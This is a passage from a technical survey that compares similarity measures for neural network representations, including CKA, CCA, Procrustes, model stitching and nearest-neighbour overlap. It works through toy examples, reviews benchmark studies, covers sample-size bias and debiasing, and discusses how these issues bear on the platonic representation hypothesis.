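To pass the test, a measure only has to score the layer at the same position higher than that layer's neighbours. It could do so by tracking any property that changes steadily with depth and doesn't depend on the starting weights, such as the amount of remaining spatial detail. The 99.3% is therefore good evidence that CKA detects something consistent about each layer, but weak evidence that the matching layers represent the same features.

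Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, and that both differed much more from untrained networks, so the similarity depended on training. When they computed CKA separately within each class and averaged the results, the scores were similar to those for all the pictures together, so the networks had more in common than how they grouped pictures by class.

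One 66-layer network reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for a similar ten-layer network. More than half of the deeper network's layers had a high CKA with its last layer, which suggested that the later layers were doing little. Linear classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this inference, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### The case against ignoring all linear maps

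We could turn X into Z by dividing its first unit by 3 and multiplying its second by 3. A measure unaffected by such rescaling would correctly treat X and Z as holding the same features. However, if the measure is also unaffected by rotations, it must be unaffected by every invertible linear map, because every such map consists of a rotation, a rescaling of the axes and another rotation. As mentioned earlier, such measures are useless for layers with at least as many units as inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove this.

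Suppose X and Y each have n rows and p columns, with p at least n, and that the rows of each matrix are linearly independent. We can add p − n rows to the bottom of each to form square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is also invertible. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows give XA = Y. A measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps therefore gives X and Y the same score against any third network.

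For example, with three inputs and three units, one network might respond to a cat, a dog and a car with (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are equally far apart. Another might respond with (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that the cat and the dog are almost identical. The measure could not distinguish these networks, but their CKA is 0.71.

The theorem can at most partly explain CCA's failure in the layer-matching test, because even the widest layers had 16,384 activations per picture, fewer than the 50,000 training pictures that Kornblith and colleagues used. A likelier reason is that CCA counts thousands of tiny components as heavily as the few large ones that the networks shared. The transformers gave another reason to keep information about scale. Their attention sublayers scaled activations differently from their feed-forward sublayers, which process each position separately.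 This difference was consistent across networks, but CCA could not detect it.

### What CKA implies about linear decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams derive CKA from a question about decoding. Let z be a target with one number per input, such as 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. For each network, choose the readout weights w that maximise

zᵀXw − ½‖w‖².

The first term rewards outputs that match the target, and the second penalises large weights. The best weights are w = Xᵀz, so the readout's output is XXᵀz, or K_X z. The inner product between the two networks' readout outputs is then zᵀK_XK_Yz. If we average this over random targets with uncorrelated entries of variance 1, only the diagonal entries of K_XK_Y remain, and their sum is ‖XᵀY‖², the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the square root of the product of the corresponding averages for each network with itself gives CKA.

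This explains the low score for X and Z. When the target is a, the readout from X outputs 36a and the readout from Z outputs 4a, so both recover the feature up to scale, and the same holds for b. But when the target is a + b, X gives 36a + 4b and Z gives 4a + 36b. The cosine between these outputs is 0.22, which equals the CKA. The readouts disagree because the penalty on large weights makes each one favour its network's stronger feature. If we penalise the size of the output instead, the average becomes a version of CCA, and X and Z agree perfectly.

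The average also hides the difference between X and Y. Their readouts agree when the target is a, but when it is b, the readout from Y outputs zero for every input. Harvey and colleagues use the eigenvectors of ½(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X) to find the targets on which two networks agree most and least. They also note that the random targets can be drawn from a distribution that favours some tasks over others. This would often be more realistic, since the standard average uses targets that assign unrelated values to two nearly identical pictures. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study the average squared difference between the readouts instead of their normalised agreement, partly because the squared difference, unlike CKA, can be estimated from a sample without bias.

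A high CKA therefore supports the claim that simple linear readouts from the two networks would usually give similar outputs on these inputs. Only scores of exactly 0 or 1 support a claim about every feature. If CKA is 1, the activations differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, so any feature that is linearly readable from one network is equally readable from the other. If CKA is 0, no feature can be perfectly readable from both. Such a feature would equal both Xw and Yv for some weights w and v, so its squared length would be wᵀXᵀYv, which is zero because XᵀY is zero.

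For scores in between, the conclusion depends on how strongly the feature is represented. Suppose that a principal component of X has an eigenvalue of λ, and that every unit of Y is uncorrelated with it. Deleting the component from K_X leaves the numerator of CKA unchanged. Since the cosine between the remaining matrix and K_Y is at most 1,

CKA(X, Y) ≤ √(1 − λ²/‖K_X‖²).

A score above this limit means that Y contains at least some trace of the component. For b in network X, the limit is 0.994, which is exactly the score Y obtained without representing b. With a CKA of 0.99, Y could still lack a component of X whose eigenvalue is up to 14% of ‖K_X‖, and with a CKA of 0.9, up to 44%.

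To test a hypothesis about a particular feature, researchers can instead fix the readout's target, as Harvey and colleagues suggest. With b as the target, the readouts from X and Z produce the same pattern across the four inputs, while the readout from Y is zero for all four.

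## Other similarity measures and tests with known answers

CKA gave networks X and Y a score of 0.99, although Y lacks feature b, and gave X and Z only 0.22, although both represent a and b. Other measures score these pairs differently because their scores are unaffected by different kinds of changes to the activations. To find out which measures to trust, researchers have tested them on networks for which they know, or assume, the right answer. No measure has performed best on every test, and few of the tests check whether two networks share a particular feature.

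### Correlation and regression

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pairs of directions whose activations correlate most strongly and averages their correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change the score. Both a and b are weighted sums of the units in X and also of the units in Z, so both correlations are 1 and CCA gives X and Z a perfect score.

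CCA can also give X and Y a perfect score, even though Y lacks b. This happens with the formula that Kornblith and colleagues use, which divides by the number of units in the smaller layer, because Y's only unit correlates perfectly with a.

Two variants of CCA reduce the influence of small, noisy components. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the smallest principal components, keeping enough to explain a fixed share of the variance. In X, a accounts for 90% of the variance and b for 10%, while Z has the opposite shares. With a threshold of 99%, SVCCA keeps both components and gives X and Z a score of 1. With a threshold of 85%, it keeps only a in X and only b in Z, and the score drops to 0. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every component but gives more weight to the directions that account for more of one network's activations. It gives X and Z a score of 1 whatever the weights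 are, because every correlation is 1.

Another measure uses linear regression to predict one layer's units from the other's, and reports the share of variance explained. Y explains 90% of the variance in X, while X explains all of the variance in Y. X and Z explain each other completely. Regressing in both directions therefore gives the right answer about all three networks. But a missing feature lowers the score only by its share of the variance, so in a real layer a missing weak feature would be hard to distinguish from noise.

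### Rotations, units and neighbours

Procrustes analysis rotates one network's cloud of points onto the other's as closely as possible, then measures how far apart they remain. For centred matrices, the cosine similarity after the best rotation is

‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For X and Y this gives 12/(2√40), or about 0.95, and for X and Z it gives 24/40, or 0.60.

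Y is therefore closer to X than Z is under Procrustes, as it is under CKA, but by a smaller margin. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) attributes the difference to how the two measures use singular values. If two layers share their principal components, Procrustes compares the singular values themselves, whereas CKA compares their squares. In X the singular values are 6 for a and 2 for b, so squaring increases their ratio from 3 to 9.

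Procrustes distance is equivalent to the Bures distance between two networks' input Gram matrices, so it cannot detect anything those matrices leave out. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams use this equivalence to prove upper and lower bounds that relate Procrustes distance to the average difference between the networks' linear readouts.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* arranges such measures by the transformations they allow before comparing two layers. The strictest allows only a reordering of the units, the next allows any rotation, and the loosest allows any invertible linear map. An adjustable parameter covers the range between the last two. For X and Z, the cosine is 0.60 with rotations alone, 0.72 with the parameter halfway, and 1 with any invertible linear map. Converting the cosine to an angle gives a true distance, so two networks that are both close to a third must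 also be fairly close to each other. CKA, RSA and the usual CCA scores lack this guarantee, which matters when clustering many networks.

Unit matching is stricter than CKA because it compares individual units. One version pairs each unit in one layer with a unit in the other and averages the correlations within pairs. The colour-and-shape layer from the earlier sections has a CKA of 1 with its rotated version, in which neither unit represents colour alone or shape alone. But the best pairing of their units has an average correlation of 0.71. One-to-one pairing requires layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams's soft matching distance removes this restriction by allowing a unit to be matched partly to each of several units in the other layer.

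Nearest-neighbour overlap discards most of the information about distance. For each input, one lists the k most similar inputs in each network, then divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. In X and Y, the nearest neighbour of each input is the one that differs only in b, but in Z it is the one that differs only in a. With k = 1, the overlap is therefore 1 for X and Y and 0 for X and Z. With k = 2, the overlap for X and Z rises to 1, because each list contains both inputs that differ in a single feature.

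| Measure | Changes it ignores | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map of either layer | 1 | 1 |
| Regression, predicting X | Any invertible linear map of the predicting layer | 0.90 | 1 |
| Procrustes cosine | Rotation and overall scale | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| CKA | Rotation and overall scale | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | Anything that preserves nearest neighbours | 1 | 0 |

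These scores are compatible because each measure uses a different criterion for when two representations are the same. A linear rule can recover the same information from X and Z, so they are the same if only that matters, but they are very different if it matters which feature dominates the activations.

### Stitching two networks together

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The experimenter takes the early layers of network 1 and the later layers of network 2, joins them with a simple trainable layer, and measures the accuracy of the combined network. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, did this with image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random starting weights, and trained only the joining layer, which was linear. With ResNet-20 networks, the combined network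 nearly always matched the accuracy of network 2, and it reached 80% of that accuracy even at the worst joining point.

Csiszárik and colleagues showed that a stitched network can be accurate without a high CKA. They stitched a ResNet to itself and trained the joining layer to keep the accuracy while lowering the CKA between the original and transformed activations. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed. When they stitched separately trained ResNets in the ordinary way, CKA averaged 0.92.

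The joining layer determines which differences between representations affect the stitching result. Shuffling the positions in every feature map in the same way would not change CKA, because a fixed shuffle is a rotation and rotations do not affect CKA. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses a joining layer that applies one linear map separately at each position. This layer cannot undo the shuffle, so the stitched network would do worse.

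Training the joining layer on the task can also make stitching too lenient. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that a layer trained this way can produce activations far outside the range that network 2 normally receives, while the stitched network still gets the right answers. This kind of stitching also failed to identify which layers of two networks corresponded. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that networks trained to use different visual cues can still be stitched together, which is a more direct problem for claims about features.

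### Similarity relative to a reader

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, propose a definition that covers both stitching and the geometric measures. The definition depends on a chosen family of predictors, such as all linear ones. A representation's usable information about a target is how much it reduces the lowest prediction loss achievable within that family. A feature encoded in a complicated nonlinear way may provide no usable information to a linear predictor but a great deal to a more flexible one.

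Two representations are functionally similar for a task if, given either one, the other provides no further usable information about the task. If X encodes everything Y does plus a feature b, X can be stitched into Y by discarding b, but Y cannot be stitched into X if the layers after X need b. Almudévar and Ortega trained joining layers in both directions for pairs of layers from 58 networks and found that the accuracies in the two directions often differed considerably.

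Representational similarity is the special case in which the task is to reconstruct the input. It is measured by predicting each representation from the other with maps from the chosen family and taking the lower of the two shares of variance explained. X and Z score 0.36, the square of their Procrustes cosine, if the family contains only rotations and overall rescaling, and 1 if it contains all linear maps. X and Y score 0.90 in both cases, because no linear map of a can recover b. Comparing scores from the two families therefore distinguishes a difference in strength from a missing feature, which no single score in the table does.

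Among fully connected networks, the version with rotations and rescaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA scores, 91% in RSA scores and 65% in SVCCA scores. CKA is thus a good proxy for this version on average, though the CKA score for X and Z is 0.22 instead of 0.36.

Almudévar and Ortega also found that pairs of networks with nearly perfect representational similarity almost always had high functional similarity, but many pairs with low representational similarity also had high functional similarity. Two networks can solve a task equally well while differing in everything the task does not require. A low representational similarity score is therefore weak evidence that they differ in any feature relevant to the task. The experiments compared only image classifiers of the same general type, so the result may not apply to language models.

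### Tracking differences in function

Ding and colleagues proposed that a similarity measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do. It should also be specific, meaning that it doesn't respond to changes that don't matter, such as a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights).

The first specificity test compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. CKA placed the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes fell between the two measures, separating layers only when they were four or five apart.

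To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original representation exceeded the usual distance between representations from two random seeds. They also trained linear probes on the remaining components to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With all components, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

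| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA thus did not detect the loss of more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, so the problem with X and Y also occurs in a real network.

Because some seeds change what a network can do, Ding and colleagues then replaced the two requirements with a single score. For a set of networks or layers, they took the most accurate one as a reference and measured how far each of the others was from it. The score is the rank correlation between these distances and the differences in accuracy.

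One test used 100 BERT models trained with different random seeds to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All did about equally well on ordinary examples. On pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. A model that relies on shared words fails on such pairs, so this test comes close to checking whether a similarity measure detects differences in a learned feature. The rank correlation between dissimilarity and difference in accuracy on these pairs was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, even though the activations came from ordinary examples.

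No measure did well on the hardest tests. When the seeds varied in both stages of training, the highest correlation with accuracy was 0.24 on sentences with antonyms and 0.12 on sentences that required arithmetic. On corrupted photographs, the highest was 0.06. Across all the language tests, the averages were 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, so Procrustes ranked first mainly because none of its results were very bad.

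### Twenty-four measures and six tests

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, built a larger benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). It has six tests:

| Test | Result expected of a good measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Less similarity between networks whose accuracies differ more |
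| Outputs | Less similarity between networks whose predictions differ more |
| Random labels | More similarity between networks trained with equally randomised labels |
| Shortcuts | More similarity between networks trained with equally reliable shortcuts |
| Augmentation | More similarity between networks trained on equally altered inputs |
| Layer order | More similarity between neighbouring layers than between distant ones |

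The first two tests use ten networks per setting, which differ only in their seeds. The next three use groups of five networks. The activations come from the last hidden layer, except in the layer-order test.

No measure was best throughout. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which *ReSi* computes with ten neighbours, was the best choice for images, although few researchers had used it for them. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

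The results also varied between models in the same domain. In the first test, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.48 for the language model SmolLM2 but −0.06 for BERT, and among image classifiers it ranged from 0.36 for ResNet-18 to −0.20 for VGG-19. Each figure comes from only 45 pairs of networks, and every network appears in nine of those pairs, so small differences between measures mean little.

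### Random walks across inputs

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, improved on several of these results by turning the centred Gram matrix K_c into the transition probabilities of a random walk. They multiply K_c by a small number α and add 1/n to every entry, which makes each row a list of probabilities. The entry for inputs i and j is the chance of moving from i to j in one step. This conversion alone doesn't change the CKA score, because CKA removes the added constant and ignores the scale.

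Taking t steps raises the matrix to the power t. Because the rows and columns of K_c sum to zero, the result is α^t K_c^t plus the same constant. This raises the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix to the power t, which gives even more weight to the largest ones than CKA does and makes this kind of measure even less suited to finding weak features. With two steps, the score for X and Z falls from 0.22 to 0.02, while the score for X and Y rises above 0.999.

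A second version multiplies the matrices from several layers of a network and computes CKA between the products. The multiplication favours patterns that the layers share. On the hardest language tests of Ding and colleagues, this version raised the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for arithmetic. On ReSi's accuracy test, it reached 0.43 for BERT, compared with 0.35 for the best earlier measure, but for SmolLM2 it reached 0.58, barely above the previous 0.57. Results on graphs were mixed.

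Part of the gain may come from access to more layers, since ReSi had given the earlier measures only the last one. Khandait and Gerken also found that layers from the whole network worked best for predicting differences in accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for predicting differences in outputs. Someone comparing two new networks would not know in advance which layers to choose.

### Identifying an architecture

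Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they predict recordings from a brain, and some treat the top-ranked network's architecture as evidence about the brain's. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this inference by replacing the brain with a target network whose architecture they knew. The six candidate networks included convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, whose recurrent connections feed activations back to earlier stages. In all but one case, the candidate with the correct architecture had different starting weights from the target.

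Linear regression usually ranked the correct architecture highest but failed to for several layers. For some layers of ResNet-18, CORnet-S scored higher than another ResNet-18, which would have led a researcher to infer recurrent connections that the target did not have. CKA always ranked the correct architecture highest, though some other architectures scored nearly as high when CKA used only 3,000 units of the target layer. Using every unit widened the gap.

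Photographs and realistic synthetic objects separated the architectures better than textures and noise did, although the texture set had only 135 pictures and each of the others had at least 3,000.

Han and colleagues then removed the exact match from the candidates and tested whether the scores could at least distinguish convolution from attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The scores of the two groups overlapped for most layers, and for some layers the group averages did not differ significantly.

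This failure is a problem for inferring a mechanism from a high score, but less of a problem for claims about features. A convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same photographs may well learn many of the same features. If they do, a good measure of shared features should give them similar scores.

### Benchmarks and named features

Most of these tests validate a measure for one purpose, such as predicting which networks will disagree or detecting that their training differed. A measure can do either without responding to any particular feature. The tests also assume that their expected answers are correct. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) ranks measures by how well they separate families of models, and finds that those allowing less flexible alignments do better. But models from different families sometimes converge on similar representations, as the paper acknowledges, and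 a measure should not separate them when they do.

ReSi's shortcut test comes closest to testing for a feature. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial cue to the training data. The cue always matched the correct label for some groups of networks and matched it less often for others. They then computed similarities on test inputs with cues assigned at random. With ResNet-18, CKA, Procrustes and neighbour overlap all scored 1, so every pair from the same group was more similar than every pair from different groups. With BERT, CKA scored 0.38 and the best measures scored 0.64.

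The ResNet result is good evidence that these measures can detect when networks differ in how much they rely on a cue. But a low CKA between two unfamiliar networks would not show whether the cause was a cue, noisy labels or something else. The test also examines only the last hidden layer, where a feature that decides the answer is likely to dominate the activations. It therefore provides little evidence about features like b in network X, which a layer represents weakly. Klabunde and colleagues suggest future tests based on the features that sparse autoencoders find, which would address named features more directly.

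Even a measure that passed such tests would depend on the choice of inputs. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) compared three measures on 27 representations and found that they gave similar rankings. But changing which conditions made up the rows of the Gram matrix shifted the estimated effect of pre-training by more than the size of the effect. In an extreme case of the three-network example, b would have the same value for every input. Centring would then remove it, and X, Y and Z would all have a CKA of 1 with each other.

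## Sample size, outliers and chance similarity

Similarity scores depend on how many inputs are used as well as which ones. Suppose someone compares two networks on only two pictures. Centring turns each network's two activation vectors into a vector and its negative, so both Gram matrices are multiples of the same table, with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. CKA is then exactly 1 for any two networks that respond differently to the two pictures, whatever features they have learned. The effect shrinks with more inputs but stays large when a layer has more units than there are inputs. A few inputs with unusually large activations can also be enough to raise or lower the score. These problems matter for the best-known claim about similarity scores, that neural networks converge on one representation of the world as they grow.

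### Why random activations look similar

Suppose the activations in two layers are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer has p units, the second has q, and both process the same n inputs. Each diagonal entry of the first layer's Gram matrix is a sum of p squares, so it is about p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products with random signs, so its typical size is about √p.

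In the numerator of CKA, the products of off-diagonal entries roughly cancel, while the n products of diagonal entries add up to about npq. The squared norm of the first matrix is about np² + n²p, and the second has the same form. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ √(p/(p + n)) × √(q/(q + n)).

Two random layers, each with as many units as there are inputs, therefore have a CKA of about 0.5, even though they share only the similarity of each input to itself. The score approaches 1 as both layers widen.

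Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give almost the same formula in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The formula predicts that CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns increases over this range. Plain CKA did rise, while a debiased version correctly showed no similarity.

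The debiased version discards the diagonal. One sets the diagonal entries of K to zero and replaces every other entry with

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + s/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and s is the sum of all entries, both taken after the diagonal has become zero. If L̃ is the corresponding matrix for the second network, the sum of the products K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ, divided by n(n − 3), is an unbiased estimate of CKA's numerator. Over many random samples of inputs, it averages to the value for the whole population of inputs. Debiased CKA is the cosine between K̃ and L̃, and unlike plain CKA it can be negative.

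Debiasing does not change which features dominate the score. For the three small networks of the earlier sections, debiased CKA is 0.99 between X and Y, although Y lacks feature b. X and Z represent the same two features, but their debiased CKA is −0.32.

### Shuffled recordings as a control

Brain recordings usually have few inputs, so they are especially prone to this bias. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with recordings from functional MRI, which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue, and from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The MRI data were three people's responses to 720 pictures, one for each class of object in the experiment. As controls, the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers or shuffled the rows so that the responses no longer matched the pictures.

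Plain CKA was high even for random numbers. It was only slightly higher for the real MRI data than for the shuffled MRI data, and it was the same for real and shuffled MEG data. Debiased CKA was zero for the random numbers, the shuffled data and the real MEG data, and slightly positive for the real MRI data. Only the debiased scores showed the pattern reported in earlier studies, in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers.

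Shuffled recordings and random numbers did not get the same plain CKA. Murphy and colleagues suggest that plain CKA responds partly to a general pattern of brain activity, but there is a simpler explanation. The average of CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly

√(d_X d_Y) / (n − 1),

where d is the participation ratio, the squared sum of a centred Gram matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. Neighbouring blocks of brain tissue tend to respond alike, so real recordings occupy fewer dimensions than random numbers in a table of the same size, and their chance score is different for that reason alone.

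Comparing networks on only four inputs establishes little. For networks X and Z, the formula gives an average CKA of 0.41 when the inputs are shuffled, which is higher than their actual CKA of 0.22.

### How many inputs and units are enough

Debiased CKA is less biased than plain CKA but not strictly unbiased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates need not be unbiased. The average squared difference between readouts, which Xiong and colleagues study instead, does not have this problem. Its square root, the centred kernel distance (CKD), is the distance between two centred Gram matrices instead of the angle. In squared form,

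CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩,

where K and L are the two centred matrices, each divided by its number of units, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the average product of their corresponding entries. The unbiased estimator omits every term that pairs an input with itself. In the first two terms it also omits those that pair a unit with itself, which matters when the recorded units are only a sample, as they are in a brain.

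The variance of this estimator is at most a constant times CKD²ε + ε², where ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q, so the smallest of the three sample sizes mostly determines the error. With 1,000 inputs and ten units from each network, ε is 0.201. With 100 inputs and 100 units from each, it is 0.03 for the same number of measurements. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise sampling about as many inputs as units. The dimension of the input space does not appear in the rate, so comparing networks on natural photographs does not require exponentially more data than comparing them on simple patterns. The error followed the predicted pattern in networks trained on ImageNet and in recordings from two monkeys. One drawback of CKD is that it changes when all of one network's activations double.

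The available guidance on sample size for CKA is empirical. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA became stable at about ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which is sensitive only to small distances, needed more images.

*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared the activations of the language model DeepSeek-V3 for English texts and their Italian translations. When the activations for each text's last 20 tokens were joined end to end into one vector, CKA was very high in the early layers, although two nearest-neighbour measures showed little similarity there. Chance similarity is a plausible cause, since joining 20 vectors multiplies the number of columns by 20 without adding inputs.

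The size of the training set affects similarity too, but in this case the networks really do differ. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples of the same noisy task. They then measured how well nearest neighbours in one network predicted those in the other. For a two-layer linear network, they derived the correlation between the two learned representations. If α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, the correlation for α above 1 is

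SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)).

With an SNR of 5, the similarity is 0.83 at α = 2 and 0.33 at α = 1.1. It falls to zero at α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every noisy example exactly. With even fewer examples it rises again, to 0.36 at α = 0.5. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar dip, and mislabelling more of the training images made the networks less alike. Each network had fitted its own noise, so a correction for chance should leave these low scores in place.

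### One input can change the score

Suppose that network X gains a third unit that is active only for the first of the four inputs. Both features are still perfectly readable, and the network's output doesn't change if the next layer gives this unit a weight of zero. But as the unit's activity grows, the CKA between the new layer and the old one falls from 1 towards 0.37.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general version. They take a copy of a layer's activations and move some of the inputs a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the gap between the moved and unmoved inputs comes to dominate the copy's Gram matrix. CKA therefore approaches the label alignment of the original layer with the labels "moved" and "unmoved", which equals

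r/(1 − r) × ‖m‖²/(mean squared length) × √d.

Here r is the share of inputs that moved, m is their average activation vector before the move, and d is the participation ratio of the original layer. The mean squared length is taken over all inputs. If one input out of 10,000 moves, its original activation vector has average length, and d is 25, the limit is about 0.0005, so two layers that agree on the other 9,999 inputs would appear to have almost nothing in common.

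The move does not affect the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues also show that when a linear boundary separates the moved inputs from the others, some direction of movement preserves both the boundary and its margins. Two networks can therefore have a low CKA even if they use exactly the same features in the same way.

Outliers can also raise CKA if two layers share them. In very deep or wide networks, maps of the CKA between every pair of layers often show a large bright block, in which many consecutive layers all have high scores with one another. One interpretation is that these layers are redundant. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the blocks to a small group of pictures. Within a block, the first principal component accounts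 for most of the variance, so CKA is close to the squared cosine between the layers' first components. Most pictures have small values on this component, but a few have values orders of magnitude above the median.

These dominant pictures had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, but plain white images did not. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of pictures, the blocks disappeared in all three networks of this type that they examined, and in one network leaving out 1% was enough.

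Correcting for chance does not remove this effect, since Nguyen and colleagues used the unbiased estimator. The blocks reflect a real feature, background colour, but they hide whatever else changes from layer to layer. The low CKA between the two networks' blocks may only mean that blue dominates one network and white the other, so it does not show whether their other features differ. Networks also seem able to perform well without dominant pictures, since penalising a large first component during training removed the blocks without lowering accuracy.

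### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Its main evidence is that better language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. Researchers measure this similarity by giving pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then comparing the two Gram matrices or sets of nearest neighbours.

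In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the analysis with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models. The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. If the activations were random and both models in a pair had the same ratio, CKA would be 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest. Real activations occupy fewer dimensions, so their chance scores are lower, but wider models still score higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues also prove that width inflates the measured score when the similarity is real. If two networks share half of the variance in every unit, their true CKA can be 0.25, yet for a fixed number of inputs the measured score approaches 1 as the layers widen.

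Larger models have a second advantage because they tend to have more layers. Researchers often do not know which layers to compare, so they compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more opportunities for a high score by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions relative to the pictures several hundred times. After each shuffle they recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. If τ is the 95th percentile of these maxima (with the real one included), a real score of s becomes

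(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the ability of the language model:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

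Debiasing without calibration left a correlation of 0.65, presumably because it corrects for width but not for the search over layers. Neighbour overlap was almost unaffected, since its expected value by chance is only 10/1,023 at any width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

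They add that distances between neighbours differ across models, because CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel fell to about zero after calibration. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a kernel treats almost every pair of inputs as unrelated. Any network's Gram matrix is then close to the identity, so CKA might miss real agreement.

Xiong and colleagues raise a different objection, that calibration by shuffling sets a zero point for the score but does not correct for an unrepresentative sample of inputs or units.

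### What remains of the hypothesis

The reanalysis leaves much of the support for the original hypothesis intact. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Global similarity therefore remained, but its growth with ability largely disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA. Huh and colleagues had also used neighbour overlap, and that part of their evidence survived. Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement, since networks with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours. A photograph and its caption have no pixels or words in common, so it's hard to attribute agreement between them to superficial properties of the inputs.

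Defenders also gained support from *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026), who note that neighbour overlap, unlike CKA, is local and considers only which inputs are related, not how strongly. To separate these two differences, they used a global measure that ignores distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also tended to rise with model size, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

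However, the tree is less global than it sounds. Unless distances are tied, it includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least 512 of its 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. This partly explains the high correlation with neighbour overlap.

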